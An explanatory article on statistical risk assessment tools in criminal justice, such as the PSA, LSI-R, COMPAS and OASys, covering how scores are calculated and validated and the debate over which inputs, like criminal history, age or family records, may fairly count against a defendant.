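# Risk Assessment Algorithms in Criminal Justice and the Dispute over What They May Take into Account

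## What risk assessment tools are and where courts use them

A risk assessment tool in criminal justice is a fixed statistical procedure that uses facts about a person, called inputs, to estimate the chance that the person will miss a court date or offend again. Judges, probation officers, prison staff and parole boards consult these estimates in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and several other countries. The inputs always include some criminal history, meaning recorded past contact with the law, and some tools also use age, work, housing, family, friends and attitudes. People have argued for decades about which of these inputs a court may fairly hold against someone.

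### From past cases to a score

Developers begin with the records of people whose later conduct they already know. HM Prison and Probation Service's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (March 2026 version) describes the procedure for England and Wales. Analysts took large samples of people serving sentences, followed them for two years in the community, and noted which characteristics were more common among those who reoffended. They weighted each characteristic by how strongly it was associated with a particular kind of reoffending; alcohol, for instance, has a large weight for violence. For a new person, a formula adds the weights that apply and converts the total into a percentage.

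A tool's outcome is the event its developers choose to predict, and it is always something an official has recorded. The English guidance counts a new offence only if it leads to a formal sanction such as a conviction or caution. American pretrial tools commonly count any new arrest or charge, along with missed court dates.

An invented tool with two inputs shows the arithmetic of logistic regression, a common type of formula. Start at −2. Add 0.3 for each past conviction, and add 0.8 if the person is under 23. Call the total *z*. Then

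risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where e is about 2.718. The conversion squeezes any total, however large or small, into a number between 0 and 1. A 40-year-old with two convictions has a total of −2 + 0.6 = −1.4, which gives a risk of about 20 percent. A 20-year-old with the same record has a total of −0.6, and a risk of about 35 percent.

The weights act on the odds (the chance that the outcome occurs divided by the chance that it does not). Each conviction multiplies the odds by about 1.35, and being under 23 multiplies them by about 2.2, so in this tool youth counts for nearly as much as three convictions. The 40-year-old would need five convictions to overtake the 20-year-old with two. Because the weights act on odds, the same 0.8 for being under 23 adds different amounts to different people's percentages. It raises the risk from 12 to 23 percent for someone with no convictions, and from 20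 to 35 percent for someone with two.

Agencies usually sort the percentages into bands, and the names of the bands can mislead. In the English guidance, a 7 percent chance of serious reoffending within two years puts a person in the "very high" band, while on the scale for all violent reoffending, anything below 30 percent is "low". The scales differ because serious reoffending is rare. The average estimate on the community caseload was about 1.6 percent in June 2023, so 7 percent is more than four times the average. But a reader who sees only the words "very high" could easily miss that about 93 in 100 people at that level will have no proven serious offence within the two years.

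### Burgess's tables and what came after

Ugwudike, in *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms* (2025), traces today's sentencing tools back to a method the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess used in 1928. Burgess studied the records of about 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons, looking for facts associated with success or failure on parole. He chose 21 and gave each man one point for every fact in his favour. A parole board could then look up how often men with the same score had violated parole.

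Burgess's scheme gave every fact the same weight. Regression, which spread through British and other justice systems from the 1990s, estimates the weights from data, as in the invented example. Machine learning can handle more inputs and find combinations that nobody specified in advance, such as a past conviction that matters more at age 20 than at 40. However, its scores are harder to trace back to the facts. Many tools in everyday use are still simple sums that a clerk could do on paper.

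All these methods use a rule that is settled before the case arrives, unlike the judgement of a psychologist or a judge. Two people with the same inputs get the same score, and anyone with follow-up data can check how often the scores were right. A judge weighs the facts afresh in each case, may weigh them differently on different days, and need not say how much each one counted. But a judge can take account of something the tool's designers did not anticipate, such as a stroke that has left the defendant unable to walk.

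On average, fixed rules predict better than judges. *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*, a report from the American research institution Brookings, gives an example from work by Jung and colleagues. In one American jurisdiction, some judges released about half of defendants and others almost 90 percent. The researchers simulated a checklist with two inputs, age and the number of past failures to appear in court. They estimated that judges following it would have detained 30 percent fewer people with no corresponding rise in misconduct. This result depends on an estimate of how detained people would have behaved if released, which nobody observed. Still, it suggests that a useful rule may need little information.

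Ugwudike objects that a risk score describes people who share a profile and cannot establish that a particular defendant will reoffend. That is true, but the same limit applies to judges, whose forecasts, as Brookings points out, also rest on how similar people have behaved in the past.

### The decisions that scores feed

Scores enter the process at several points, and the legal position of the person differs at each.

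Before trial, a judge must decide whether to detain or release a defendant who has not been convicted of the charges, and on what conditions to allow release. The relevant risks are that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime in the months before the case ends. A local framework typically converts the tool's scores into a recommendation, with stricter conditions for higher scores, but the judge does not have to follow it.

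At sentencing, the score is one piece of information the court uses to decide the punishment. It usually appears in a pre-sentence report written by a probation officer. In England and Wales, according to Ugwudike, the report should contain both the scores and the officer's own recommendation. In 2022, courts passed 89 percent of the immediate prison sentences that such reports proposed. Courts and officers therefore mostly agree, but the figure does not measure how much the score contributed to that agreement, since both have read the same file.

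Probation services use scores to decide how closely to supervise someone and which programmes to require. A high score may bring help, such as a place in drug treatment, as well as closer supervision.

Prisons use risk assessment tools to set security levels. The Prison Reform Trust's *Response to the Joint Committee on Human Rights’ inquiry* (2025) describes one such tool in England and Wales, the Violence in Prisons Estimator, which forecasts how many violent incidents a prisoner will be involved in over the next year. Its inputs are age, past violence in custody, assault rates and time served. It supports about 50,000 security categorisations and 83,000 recategorisations a year, so a prisoner may be the subject of several statistical forecasts during one sentence.

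Parole boards, finally, decide on release from prison, which was Burgess's original problem.

### Three designs and their inputs

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is used for decisions before trial. Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*). It has nine inputs: age at arrest; whether the current charge is violent; whether another charge was pending; past misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions; missed court dates in the last two years; older missed court dates; and any past sentence to jail or prison. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Court staff can fill it in from records without speaking to the defendant, which is useful because a judge may have to decide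 within hours of an arrest.

The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, or LSI-R, comes from Canadian correctional psychology and has a different purpose. Its designers wanted it to identify what treatment should address as well as estimate risk. It therefore covers a wider range of inputs, with 54 items in ten areas: criminal history, education and employment, finances, family and marriage, accommodation, leisure, companions, alcohol and drugs, emotional and personal problems, and attitudes. Criminal history is a static input, which people cannot reduce through their own efforts, so it gives a probation officer nothing to work on. Employment and drug use are dynamic inputs, which can change. An assessor interviews the person, checks the file and marks each item as present or absent. The score is the number of items present, which is close to Burgess's method.

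COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial American product. Its full questionnaire has 137 questions, some answered from records and others by the person being assessed. It asks about much the same social circumstances as the LSI-R but more about attitudes and personality, with statements for the person to agree or disagree with. Most of the answers go into separate scales that describe the person's needs. Only a small part of the questionnaire is used to calculate the recidivism scores, although critics often speak as though every question affected them. Outsiders cannot determine exactly how the scoring works. When Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man, challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing, the company had declined to release enough information for him to see how it calculated his score.

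| | PSA | LSI-R | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Release before trial | Supervision and treatment, sometimes sentencing | Supervision and sentencing, in some places release before trial |
| Criminal history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age | Age at arrest | Only through early first arrest | Current age and age at first arrest |
| Work, housing, family, friends | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attitudes | No | A few items | Yes |
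| Personality | No | No separate scale | Yes, in the full questionnaire |
| Where the facts come from | Records | Interview and records | Records, interview and questionnaire |

### OASys in England and Wales

The Offender Assessment System (OASys), which prison and probation staff across England and Wales have used since the early 2000s, combines these approaches. An officer completes sections on the offence, accommodation, education and employment, money, relationships, lifestyle and associates, drugs, alcohol, emotional wellbeing, thinking and behaviour, attitudes, and health. Some of the answers are then used in statistical predictors.

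The oldest of these predictors used few inputs. *UK*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, lists those of one version as gender, the number of previous sanctions, the type of offence, and the person's age at the current conviction and at the first sanction. Two further predictors added the officer's scores on matters such as housing, employability, drug misuse and temper control. The current set, introduced in March 2026, still separates static inputs from dynamic ones. Each predictor of non-sexual reoffending has a brief version that uses only static inputs, for when there has been no interview, and an extended version that adds dynamic ones. The predictor of sexual reoffending, which is for men only, uses only static inputs. The score for serious violence falls with every month that a person spends in the community without a new conviction or return to custody, up to 36 months.

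HM Prison and Probation Service tells its officers to treat the percentage as a starting point, then to consider the person's circumstances and how soon harm might occur before assigning one of four risk levels. An officer may therefore put someone in a higher or lower level than the score alone would suggest.

Sources disagree about whether OASys counts as artificial intelligence. Statewatch calls it an AI system that uses machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, states that it "does not incorporate AI" and classes it as a structured actuarial assessment. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since even a plain regression learns its weights from data. It probably matters more to the person being assessed that the weights stay fixed until analysts revise them.

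The Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2025), a reply to questions about OASys, reports that the database held 7,090,636 assessments in January 2025, with 476,474 completed in the preceding year. The number of people assessed is lower because staff reassess the same person during a sentence. The ministry refused to release the manual, arguing that people who knew the exact criteria might shape their answers to get lower scores.

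A new service, Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS), is due to replace OASys, though more slowly than some accounts suggest. It went into a pilot in December 2024, and McClory-Tiarks and colleagues, writing in July 2026, expected it to replace OASys that year. The government's digital roadmap page, *Prisons and probation*, records the national launch of one part, the ARNS sentence plan, in April 2026, but its list of next steps, which runs into 2027, gives no date for replacing the risk assessment itself. A contract notice of August 2026 for building parts of ARNS, reproduced in D3 Tenders' *Assess Risk, Needs & Strengths (ARNS) Project* (2026), still describes the replacement as a future step. OASys thus appears to remain the working system.

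### Measuring whether a score is any good

Disputes about the tools involve a few statistical terms, which one table of invented counts can define. Suppose a tool estimates each person's chance of reoffending as either 20 percent (low risk) or 60 percent (high risk). Courts release 100 people from each of two groups and then see who reoffends.

| | High risk, reoffended | High risk, did not | Low risk, reoffended | Low risk, did not |
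|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Group B | 12 | 8 | 16 | 64 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs. In group A it is 40 percent (30 + 10 out of 100), and in group B it is 28 percent.

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had rated high risk. It is 20 out of 60 in group A, or 33 percent, and 8 out of 72 in group B, or 11 percent. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool had not rated high risk. It is 10 out of 40 in group A, or 25 percent, and 16 out of 28 in group B, or 57 percent.

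A tool is calibrated if about 20 percent of the people given a 20 percent risk go on to have the outcome, and the same holds for every other estimate. The invented tool is calibrated in both groups. Of group A's 50 high-risk people, 30 reoffended (60 percent), and of its 50 low-risk people, 10 did (20 percent). The shares in group B are the same. Real tools drift out of calibration, and analysts have to adjust the formulas when patterns of offending change. An official evaluation of OASys, which Statewatch quotes, found proven reoffending "significantly below the predicted rate".

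Predictive parity is a narrower condition. It requires the same share of people rated high risk to have the outcome in every group, and here the share is 60 percent in both. The share does not have to match the tool's estimate. If 45 percent of the high-risk people in each group had reoffended, the tool would still have predictive parity but would no longer be calibrated.

So the invented tool is calibrated and has predictive parity, but a person in group A who will not reoffend is three times as likely to receive a high rating as one in group B. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported this kind of gap between Black and white defendants whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida.

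The last term, AUC (area under the curve), measures how well a tool ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Group A has 2,400 possible pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not. The reoffender has the higher score in 1,200 of them and the two tie in 1,000, so the AUC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it would be the same if the tool's two estimates were 2 and 6 percent, although those percentages would be badly wrong.

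Values near that level are common in practice. Severson and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.67 to 0.70 for the PSA in Kentucky. In the New Mexico county that includes Albuquerque, an earlier study found 0.64 for both missed court dates and new criminal activity, and only 0.57 for violence. Even AUCs this low can accompany large differences in outcomes between the lowest and highest scores. In their own analysis of 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico judicial districts, Severson and colleagues found that 90 percent of defendants with the lowest risk score for missing court appeared, compared with 48.5 percent of those with the highest.

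## When a prediction may count against someone, and which facts it may rest on

A court can learn from a calibrated score how often similar people reoffend, but not whether that risk justifies taking away someone's liberty or whether the state may fairly hold the facts behind the score against them. The answers to those last two questions depend on whether the person is awaiting trial or has already been convicted.

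### Detention before trial

*Dangerous Defendants* (Mayson, 2018) reports that around half a million people are in American jails awaiting trial on any given day. Nearly all of them could leave if they paid the bail a court had set. Reformers want judges to sort defendants by risk instead of ability to pay, chiefly by the risk of a new crime unrelated to the pending charge. The designers of a risk assessment tool have to put a number on that risk because they must choose the score at which a defendant counts as high risk, whereas a judge who relies on intuition never has to quantify it.

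As with the English risk bands, the label "high risk" can mislead. In Mayson's figures, defendants in the top bracket of the federal pretrial tool had a 10 percent chance of rearrest for any crime before trial. For the high-risk group on Florida's tool, the chance was 16 percent over six months. People whom the PSA flagged for violence had about an 8 percent chance of rearrest on a violent charge within six months. If a court detained 100 people with that flag, about 92 of them would not have been arrested for violence in those six months had they been released.

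In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a federal statute that permits detaining people before trial because they are considered dangerous. The Court reasoned in part that governments already restrain some people without a conviction, such as mentally unstable people who endanger the public, a passage the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) quotes in a critical commentary. Mayson and Stevenson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, read the decision as apparently resting only on whether the public's interest in security outweighs the individual's interest in liberty. But the Court did not say how dangerous a person must be, and the harms on each side are hard to value.

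Mayson uses a thought experiment to approach the missing number. A state runs a risk assessment tool at its driving licence office. The tool uses criminal records to identify visitors with at least a 16 percent chance of arrest in the next six months, and officials detain them briefly. Most people would find this intolerable, yet the defendants in Florida's high-risk group pose the same risk. Unless something else about the defendants justifies treating them differently, a state should not detain them if it would not detain the visitors.

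Mayson concludes that there is no clear constitutional, moral or practical line between a defendant and an equally dangerous person who faces no charge. The charge adds no evidence of danger here, because the two people's risk is equal once every fact about them has gone into the estimate. Nor can the charge justify punishment, since no court has convicted the defendant. There are practical differences, such as the fact that a defendant's detention ends with the trial, but Mayson does not think they are enough to draw a clear line.

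Her argument does not set the threshold, since someone willing to detain drivers at 16 percent could consistently detain defendants too. It also has little bearing on detention to prevent flight, because only a defendant can miss a trial. A record of missed court dates may therefore justify restrictions on a defendant that would make no sense for the driver.

### Sentencing and the limits of desert

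After a conviction the state may punish, and on most theories the punishment should depend at least partly on what the person deserves (desert), given how serious the offence was and how much they were to blame for it. A forecast concerns something the person has not done, so it cannot increase the punishment they deserve.

The criminologist Norval Morris developed the best-known compromise, limiting retributivism, from the 1970s onward. He argued that what an offender deserves is too imprecise to determine an exact sentence, but can rule out sentences that are plainly too harsh or too lenient. Within those limits, a court may pursue other aims, including preventing further crime. If a burglary merits two to four years, for example, the court may give a low-risk burglar two years and a high-risk burglar four, but it may not give anyone six, however high the risk score. Morris also wanted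 reliable evidence that the person was substantially more likely to offend than others with a similar record and a similar crime.

The wider the range, the more a prediction can change the sentence. In this example, the high-risk burglar serves twice as long as the low-risk one for the same crime, solely because of the prediction. The high-risk burglar spends the extra two years in prison whether the difference is described as a penalty for high risk or as a discount that only low-risk people receive.

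Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, rejects prediction in punishment altogether, arguing that it conflicts with negative retributivism, the view that punishment must not exceed what a person deserves. Morris's scheme keeps within such a limit, so the limit alone does not rule it out. Ruling it out requires a further claim, and this is what the two camps disagree about. The claim is that every month of a sentence must be justified by what the person did, and that a court's permission to impose up to four years is not a reason to impose all four.

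Michael Tonry, another criminologist, objects both to the predictions and to the facts they rest on. He argues that nobody deserves more punishment for being young or male, or for social circumstances that are more common among poor and minority defendants. He adds that predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. A defender of Morris can answer that an error at sentencing is less serious than one before trial, because the person still serves no more than the offence merits. That answer holds only if the offence merits the top of the sentencing range. Legislatures set many maximum sentences for other reasons, such as deterrence or a public outcry, and if a court treats such a maximum as the most a defendant deserves, the defendant loses the protection Morris intended.

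An input can therefore be acceptable in one decision and not in another. Drug dependence may make a defendant more likely to miss court, and a judge can respond with reminders or an offer of treatment without judging blame. At sentencing, the same dependence may raise the predicted risk while making the person less blameworthy, so a court that lengthens the sentence because of it adds punishment for a fact that arguably should reduce it. For a probation officer deciding who gets a treatment place, dependence is the reason to offer one.

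The psychologist John Monahan, whose work the University of Virginia School of Law summarises, warns against confusing risk with blame, or risk assessment with risk reduction. Knowing that unemployed people reoffend more often may help an agency choose whom to train for work, but it does not show that a longer prison term would make any of them less likely to reoffend afterwards. A fact used to assign someone to services may also lead to jail if a court orders the person to attend a programme and jails those who miss sessions.

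### Treating a person as an individual

Another objection would apply even if the tool were perfectly calibrated and the extra restriction small. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The state may impose a special burden on a person only because of that person's own conduct.
2. A risk score is the frequency with which other people with the same inputs had the outcome.
3. Other people's conduct is not the person's own.
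4. So the state may not impose a special burden on a person because of a risk score.

The standard reply, which Brookings gives, is that judges also generalise from other cases. Barbara Underwood examined the contrast between statistical and individual judgement in *Law and the Crystal Ball* (1979), long before the current tools. A judge who expects a man to threaten his wife again because he has done so twice is relying on beliefs about how such men behave. Adding detail narrows the group of comparable people but does not remove the need for one, because nobody could forecast the behaviour of a person who resembled no one else in any relevant way. Discarding the tools would not free courts from making predictions either. Geddes observes in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that almost every decision point in criminal justice calls for one.

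The reply shows that judges and tools are in the same position, but not that detaining people on a forecast is permissible. Someone convinced by the argument can conclude that judges should stop detaining people on forecasts too. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to deny that special burdens must always be based on the person's own conduct. Quarantine is a plausible counterexample, since the state confines people who may be infectious even though they have done nothing wrong. But quarantine is usually short, and it does not imply that the person is likely to commit a crime.

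Some critics put the objection in terms of autonomy. Ravid (2026), in *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, argues that risk tools turn the subject of criminal law from an autonomous individual into "merely a predicted object". Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, worries that they may treat people as predestined to offend. But a 20 percent estimate does not imply predestination, because everyone in the group may be choosing freely, and most of them choose not to offend. Any wrong probably lies in what the state does with the estimate.

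Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, takes that view and tries to identify the interest that a right to individual treatment protects. A tool with many inputs can tailor its estimates more finely than broad sentencing categories do, so the interest cannot be in more personalised decisions. The presumption that people obey the law explains part of the objection to statistical sentencing, but people still object after a conviction has defeated that presumption. She also points out that a belief which justifies serious harm should be hard to overturn with new information. A bare statistic fails this standard because one fact the tool leaves out may change the estimate sharply.

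On her own account, the right is a claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the law. Crimes by some people do not weaken the claim of others, who merely resemble them, against bearing extra costs. From this she derives three conditions for using any fact as a predictor in criminal law:

- **Control:** people must be able to avoid the input by their own deliberate action.
- **Transparency:** people must be able to know that officials use the input, and roughly how.
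- **Burdens:** if the input imposes extra burdens that people cannot avoid, the benefits to those same people must be greater.

The burdens condition gives a principled reason to distinguish services from sentences. A man placed on a literacy course because of his poor schooling may gain more than he loses, but if he spends six more months in prison for the same reason, he bears the burden and any benefit goes to other people.

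Under these conditions, Jorgensen rules out age, gender and race because people cannot avoid them. She also rules out neighbourhood, income, education, previous police contact and the arrest records of acquaintances, because using them further burdens people who are already disadvantaged. She accepts that this would bar the most common uses of the tools in bail decisions and street crime. She considers their use in financial crime more promising, partly because the people who would face extra scrutiny are mostly well off.

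The Ministry of Justice withheld the OASys manual because transparency lets people shape their answers. Jorgensen replies that this gaming does harm only when an input is easy to change and changing it does not change the real risk. A defendant who starts attending court to improve a score has also become a lower risk, but someone who learns to tick "disagree" beside a statement excusing theft may not have changed at all. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for attitude questions than for court records.

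A harder problem for her position is that a tool confined to the permitted inputs might, as she concedes, predict too poorly to justify its use. People who live near released offenders could reply that they, too, should not have to bear more than their fair share of burdens, and that many of them are poor. She answers that a lower average risk of crime cannot compensate the particular person who loses liberty for it. This will not persuade anyone who thinks that large enough benefits to others can justify a small restriction.

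The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Buck v. Davis* (2017) contains something close to the control condition. A Texas jury could sentence Duane Buck to death only if it found that he was likely to commit further violence. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, Buck's own lawyer called a psychologist who thought Buck probably would not be violent but testified that being black made him statistically more likely to be. Texas argued that the sentence should stand because the defence had introduced the evidence. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Grants Relief to Texas Death Row Inmate Duane Buck* reports that the Court rejected this argument and held that the lawyer's conduct had violated Buck's right to counsel. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the majority opinion, which the Death Penalty Information Center quotes, that the "law punishes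 people for what they do, not who they are" and condemned punishment based on an "immutable characteristic".

The holding is narrower than those words, which, read literally, would bar age and sex from sentencing, and perhaps forecasts of every kind. It concerned race and the duties of defence counsel, and it left in place the Texas rule that required the jury to predict violence. Whether the Constitution also forbids other inputs remains in dispute. Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, argues that demographic and socioeconomic inputs at sentencing violate the Equal Protection Clause. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, however, rejected an appeal by Eric Loomis, who, *Assessing Risk* recounts, had complained about gender.

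### Six tests for an input

Arguments about a particular input usually appeal to one or more of six tests. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) traces several of them to existing ideas. Relevance, reliability and respect for privacy are familiar from the law of evidence. Control comes from luck egalitarianism, the view that people should answer for their choices but not for their bad luck. The link with blame comes from the theory of punishment.

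- **Prediction:** the outcome is more common among people with the input, and the input improves the estimate when added to the others.
- **Reliable measurement:** different assessors would record the same answer, and the answer would be true.
- **Control:** the person could have avoided the input or can now change it.
- **Blame:** the input bears on how much punishment the present offence deserves.
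- **Privacy:** officials can collect it without intruding on matters that are none of the state's business.
- **No cycle of disadvantage:** acting on the input does not help to produce more of the same input, or more crime.

Three inputs give very different results.

| Test | Past robbery conviction | Brother's conviction | Impulsive temperament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Generally yes | Possibly, through shared circumstances | Plausibly |
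| Reliable measurement | Good, from court records | Good if someone checks the record | Weak if it rests on a few questions |
| Control | Over the act, but not over the record now | None | Partial |
| Blame | Disputed | None | May reduce it |
| Privacy | Little intrusion | Brings in another person's history | Considerable intrusion |
| No cycle | Can feed one | Can feed one | Depends on the response |

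Control has two meanings in the robbery case. The robber chose to commit the crime, which matters to anyone who thinks people should answer for their choices. But the conviction is now a static input, which matters to anyone who wants a score to reward change. Blame is also difficult to assess because, although the robbery was blameworthy, a court has already punished it, and theorists disagree about whether it makes a later offence worse.

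Theoretical control over a factor may not be enough either. In a 2014 speech that Jorgensen quotes, Eric Holder, then US attorney general, listed education, socioeconomic background and neighbourhood among "static factors and immutable characteristics", although people can, strictly speaking, change all three. Jorgensen's standard is that a person must have a real chance of avoiding the input, and a teenager in a high-crime neighbourhood does not have one.

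A person doesn't control a brother's conviction and isn't to blame for it, yet inputs of this kind are in use. Dancy lists the criminality of family and friends among the facts that can raise a score, along with parental neglect and experience of domestic violence. The brother's conviction may well be predictive, since brothers often share a neighbourhood, friends and an upbringing. But its effect can also compound within a family. If one brother's record lengthens the other's sentence, two records then count against their sister. A probation officer looking for housing for a man on release has a better reason to ask about his brother, because a flat shared with a brother who sells drugs may be a bad place to send him. The officer is using the fact to choose among addresses, which need not disadvantage the man.

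Temperament is hard to measure. One COMPAS personality question is about the ability to "sweet talk" people, and a candid person may score worse on it than a dishonest one. Even a good measurement would leave open whether an impulsive temperament should count against someone. Nobody chooses such a temperament, but people can learn to manage it, so control is a matter of degree. Acting on impulse may also reduce blame, because a planned assault is usually worse than a sudden one. A court that lengthened a sentence for impulsiveness would then be relying on a fact that makes the offence less culpable. The same fact is directly useful for assigning someone to a course on self-control.

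An input can pass the control test and still be objectionable. If single people reoffended more often, a tool could add points for being unmarried, and people could lower their scores by marrying. The state would then be penalising a private choice. Underwood warned against uncontrollable inputs and, for this reason, also against controllable ones that concern private behaviour.

No agreed formula combines the six tests, and how much each one matters depends on the decision. An input used to lengthen a sentence must bear on blame, or at least not suggest that the person is less to blame. Before trial, blame for the charged offence is not yet established, so prediction, measurement and control matter more. For an offer of help that a person is free to refuse, it is mostly enough that the input identifies who would benefit and was collected without undue intrusion.

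### Which inputs the public thinks fair

Surveys indicate which of these considerations people use, though they cannot settle which inputs are fair. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 576 Americans in September and October 2017. The researchers described judges in Broward County using a computer program to help decide who could get bail. They then named ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire, one at a time and with a sample question for each, and respondents rated how fair it was to use each kind on a seven-point scale. The table gives the shares of 196 workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk who rated each kind above and below neutral.

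| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Criminal attitudes | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
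| Education and school behaviour | 21% | 71% |

These workers were more liberal and better educated than the general population. The other 380 respondents, whom a survey firm had chosen to match the census more closely, ranked the inputs in a similar order but agreed less with one another and were more willing to call an input fair. The scenario may also have made the program sound more intrusive than it is, since most of the COMPAS questionnaire is not used to calculate the recidivism scores.

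Respondents also rated each input on eight properties, including relevance, reliability, privacy and control (whether a person could change the input by choice). The researchers then estimated how each property affected the odds that someone would call the input fair. One extra point of relevance on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds by 2.47, while one extra point of control multiplied them by only 1.18. Moving all six points from the bottom of the control scale to the top multiplies the odds by about 2.7 (1.18 to the sixth power), barely more than a single point of relevance does. Control is central to Jorgensen's account, but it influenced these respondents much less than relevance did. Each extra point of belief that an input would create a vicious cycle multiplied the odds by 0.84.

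A single formula based on the eight properties predicted about 88 percent of the fairness judgements. The researchers infer that people weigh the properties in much the same way and disagree mainly about the facts, especially about what causes what. If so, better evidence could narrow the dispute. But some respondents may have rated an input irrelevant because they already disliked it. The researchers asked a separate group only about the properties and got similar ratings, so the fairness question was not distorting the answers, although opinions people already held may have.

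None of the ten inputs was age, sex or race. *Evidence-based sentencing* (Scurich and Monahan, 2016) reported both public openness and public opposition to using those three to match prison terms to the likelihood of reoffending. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020, later revised with data from December 2021) included all three in a survey about bail. Its 329 American respondents rated the fairness of eight inputs from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. They rated the current charge and adult record as largely fair, juvenile records as less fair, and age, gender and race as unfair.

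Politics made the clearest difference to the ratings. For respondents aged 18 to 24 who were not male, not white, and had neither a degree nor any relevant experience, the estimated rating for the number of prior offences was 5.4 if they were very liberal and 6.2 if they were very conservative. The corresponding estimates were 3.4 and 5.0 for juvenile misdemeanours, 2.6 and 3.5 for age, 1.4 and 1.8 for gender, and 1.1 and 1.8 for race. The two groups would therefore disagree about whether juvenile misdemeanours are fair to use, but both would rate age, gender and race as unfair. Respondents across the political spectrum ranked the inputs in nearly the same order.

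People who had attended a bail hearing rated the two juvenile inputs 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than others did. Only about 48 people, or 15 percent of the sample, had attended one, and the survey cannot show whether the experience changed their views. Still, the finding suggests that a panel of only officials and technical experts could miss objections that people with direct experience of bail would raise.

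Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also describe a 2021 study in which Michele Albach and James Wright extended the questions to six settings: bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. People's judgements of inputs were mostly consistent across settings. This is some evidence against the view that fairness depends on the decision, since some of the settings distribute help, while a bail decision can deprive a person of liberty. However, none of the comparisons tested the distinction directly by asking the same people whether a fact that may be used to justify giving a defendant a treatment place may also be used to justify a longer sentence.

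## Criminal history as an input

Every tool described so far uses criminal history, and respondents in the bail surveys rated it among the fairest inputs. Critics mostly accept that past conduct matters, but they object to what a record contains. A record lists what police, prosecutors and courts did about a person's conduct, so it leaves out undetected crimes and may include unproven accusations.

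### The case for counting it

Criminal history predicts new arrests better than the other factors the tools measure. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, tested the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which American federal probation officers use to plan supervision. The criminal history items alone had an AUC of 0.71 for any new arrest, compared with 0.62 for education and employment, 0.60 for social networks, 0.58 for drug and alcohol problems, and 0.55 for attitudes. The comparison slightly overstates how well criminal history predicts arrest, because the PCRA includes being young in the criminal history score, where it accounts for up to two of the nine points.

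Criminal records are easy to consult, and a defendant can point out mistakes in them. A defendant's conviction, unlike a brother's, usually concerns the defendant's own acts, but an arrest is primarily the act of a police officer.

The remaining argument is that sentencing law already counts previous convictions, so a tool that counts them adds nothing new in principle. Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines, for example, sort people into five categories by the number and seriousness of their earlier offences. According to the Pennsylvania Code's *Prior record score*, the confinement recommended for the second-highest category can be about double what a first offender would get for the same crime. The strength of this argument depends on the reasons for such increases, which legal theorists dispute.

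### Whether repeat offenders deserve more

The Pennsylvania guidelines give two reasons for counting a defendant's criminal record: repeat offenders are more culpable, and they are more likely to offend again. Defenders of the tools cannot rely on the second reason, because courts that lengthen sentences for risk are already punishing on a prediction, which is the practice in dispute. Defenders must therefore argue that repeat offenders are more culpable, so that a second burglary is worse than an identical first one.

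Critics reply that the increase punishes a person twice. Suppose two men commit identical burglaries, and the one with an earlier conviction gets an extra year. He has already served his sentence for the earlier crime, and without that conviction he would not be serving the extra year. Courts, including the U.S. Supreme Court in *Gryger v. Burke* (1948), answer that they are punishing only the new burglary, which is more serious because it is a repetition. This answer deals with the constitutional ban on double jeopardy, but it does not explain why repetition makes a crime more serious.

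One explanation is that a conviction puts a person on notice. Someone who has been tried and sentenced has a stronger duty to arrange his life so that he does not offend again, and if he reoffends, he fails in that duty as well as committing the new crime. But most burglars already knew that burglary was wrong when they first committed it. A record also makes it harder to find work and housing, so the person may be less able to fulfill that duty.

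The philosopher Andrew von Hirsch proposed a more limited theory, the progressive loss of mitigation. Courts give first offenders a discount because anyone can lapse once. The discount shrinks with each conviction until it runs out, after which the person gets the ordinary sentence for the offence. The theory justifies treating a first burglary more leniently than a third, but it gives no reason to treat a tenth more harshly than a fifth.

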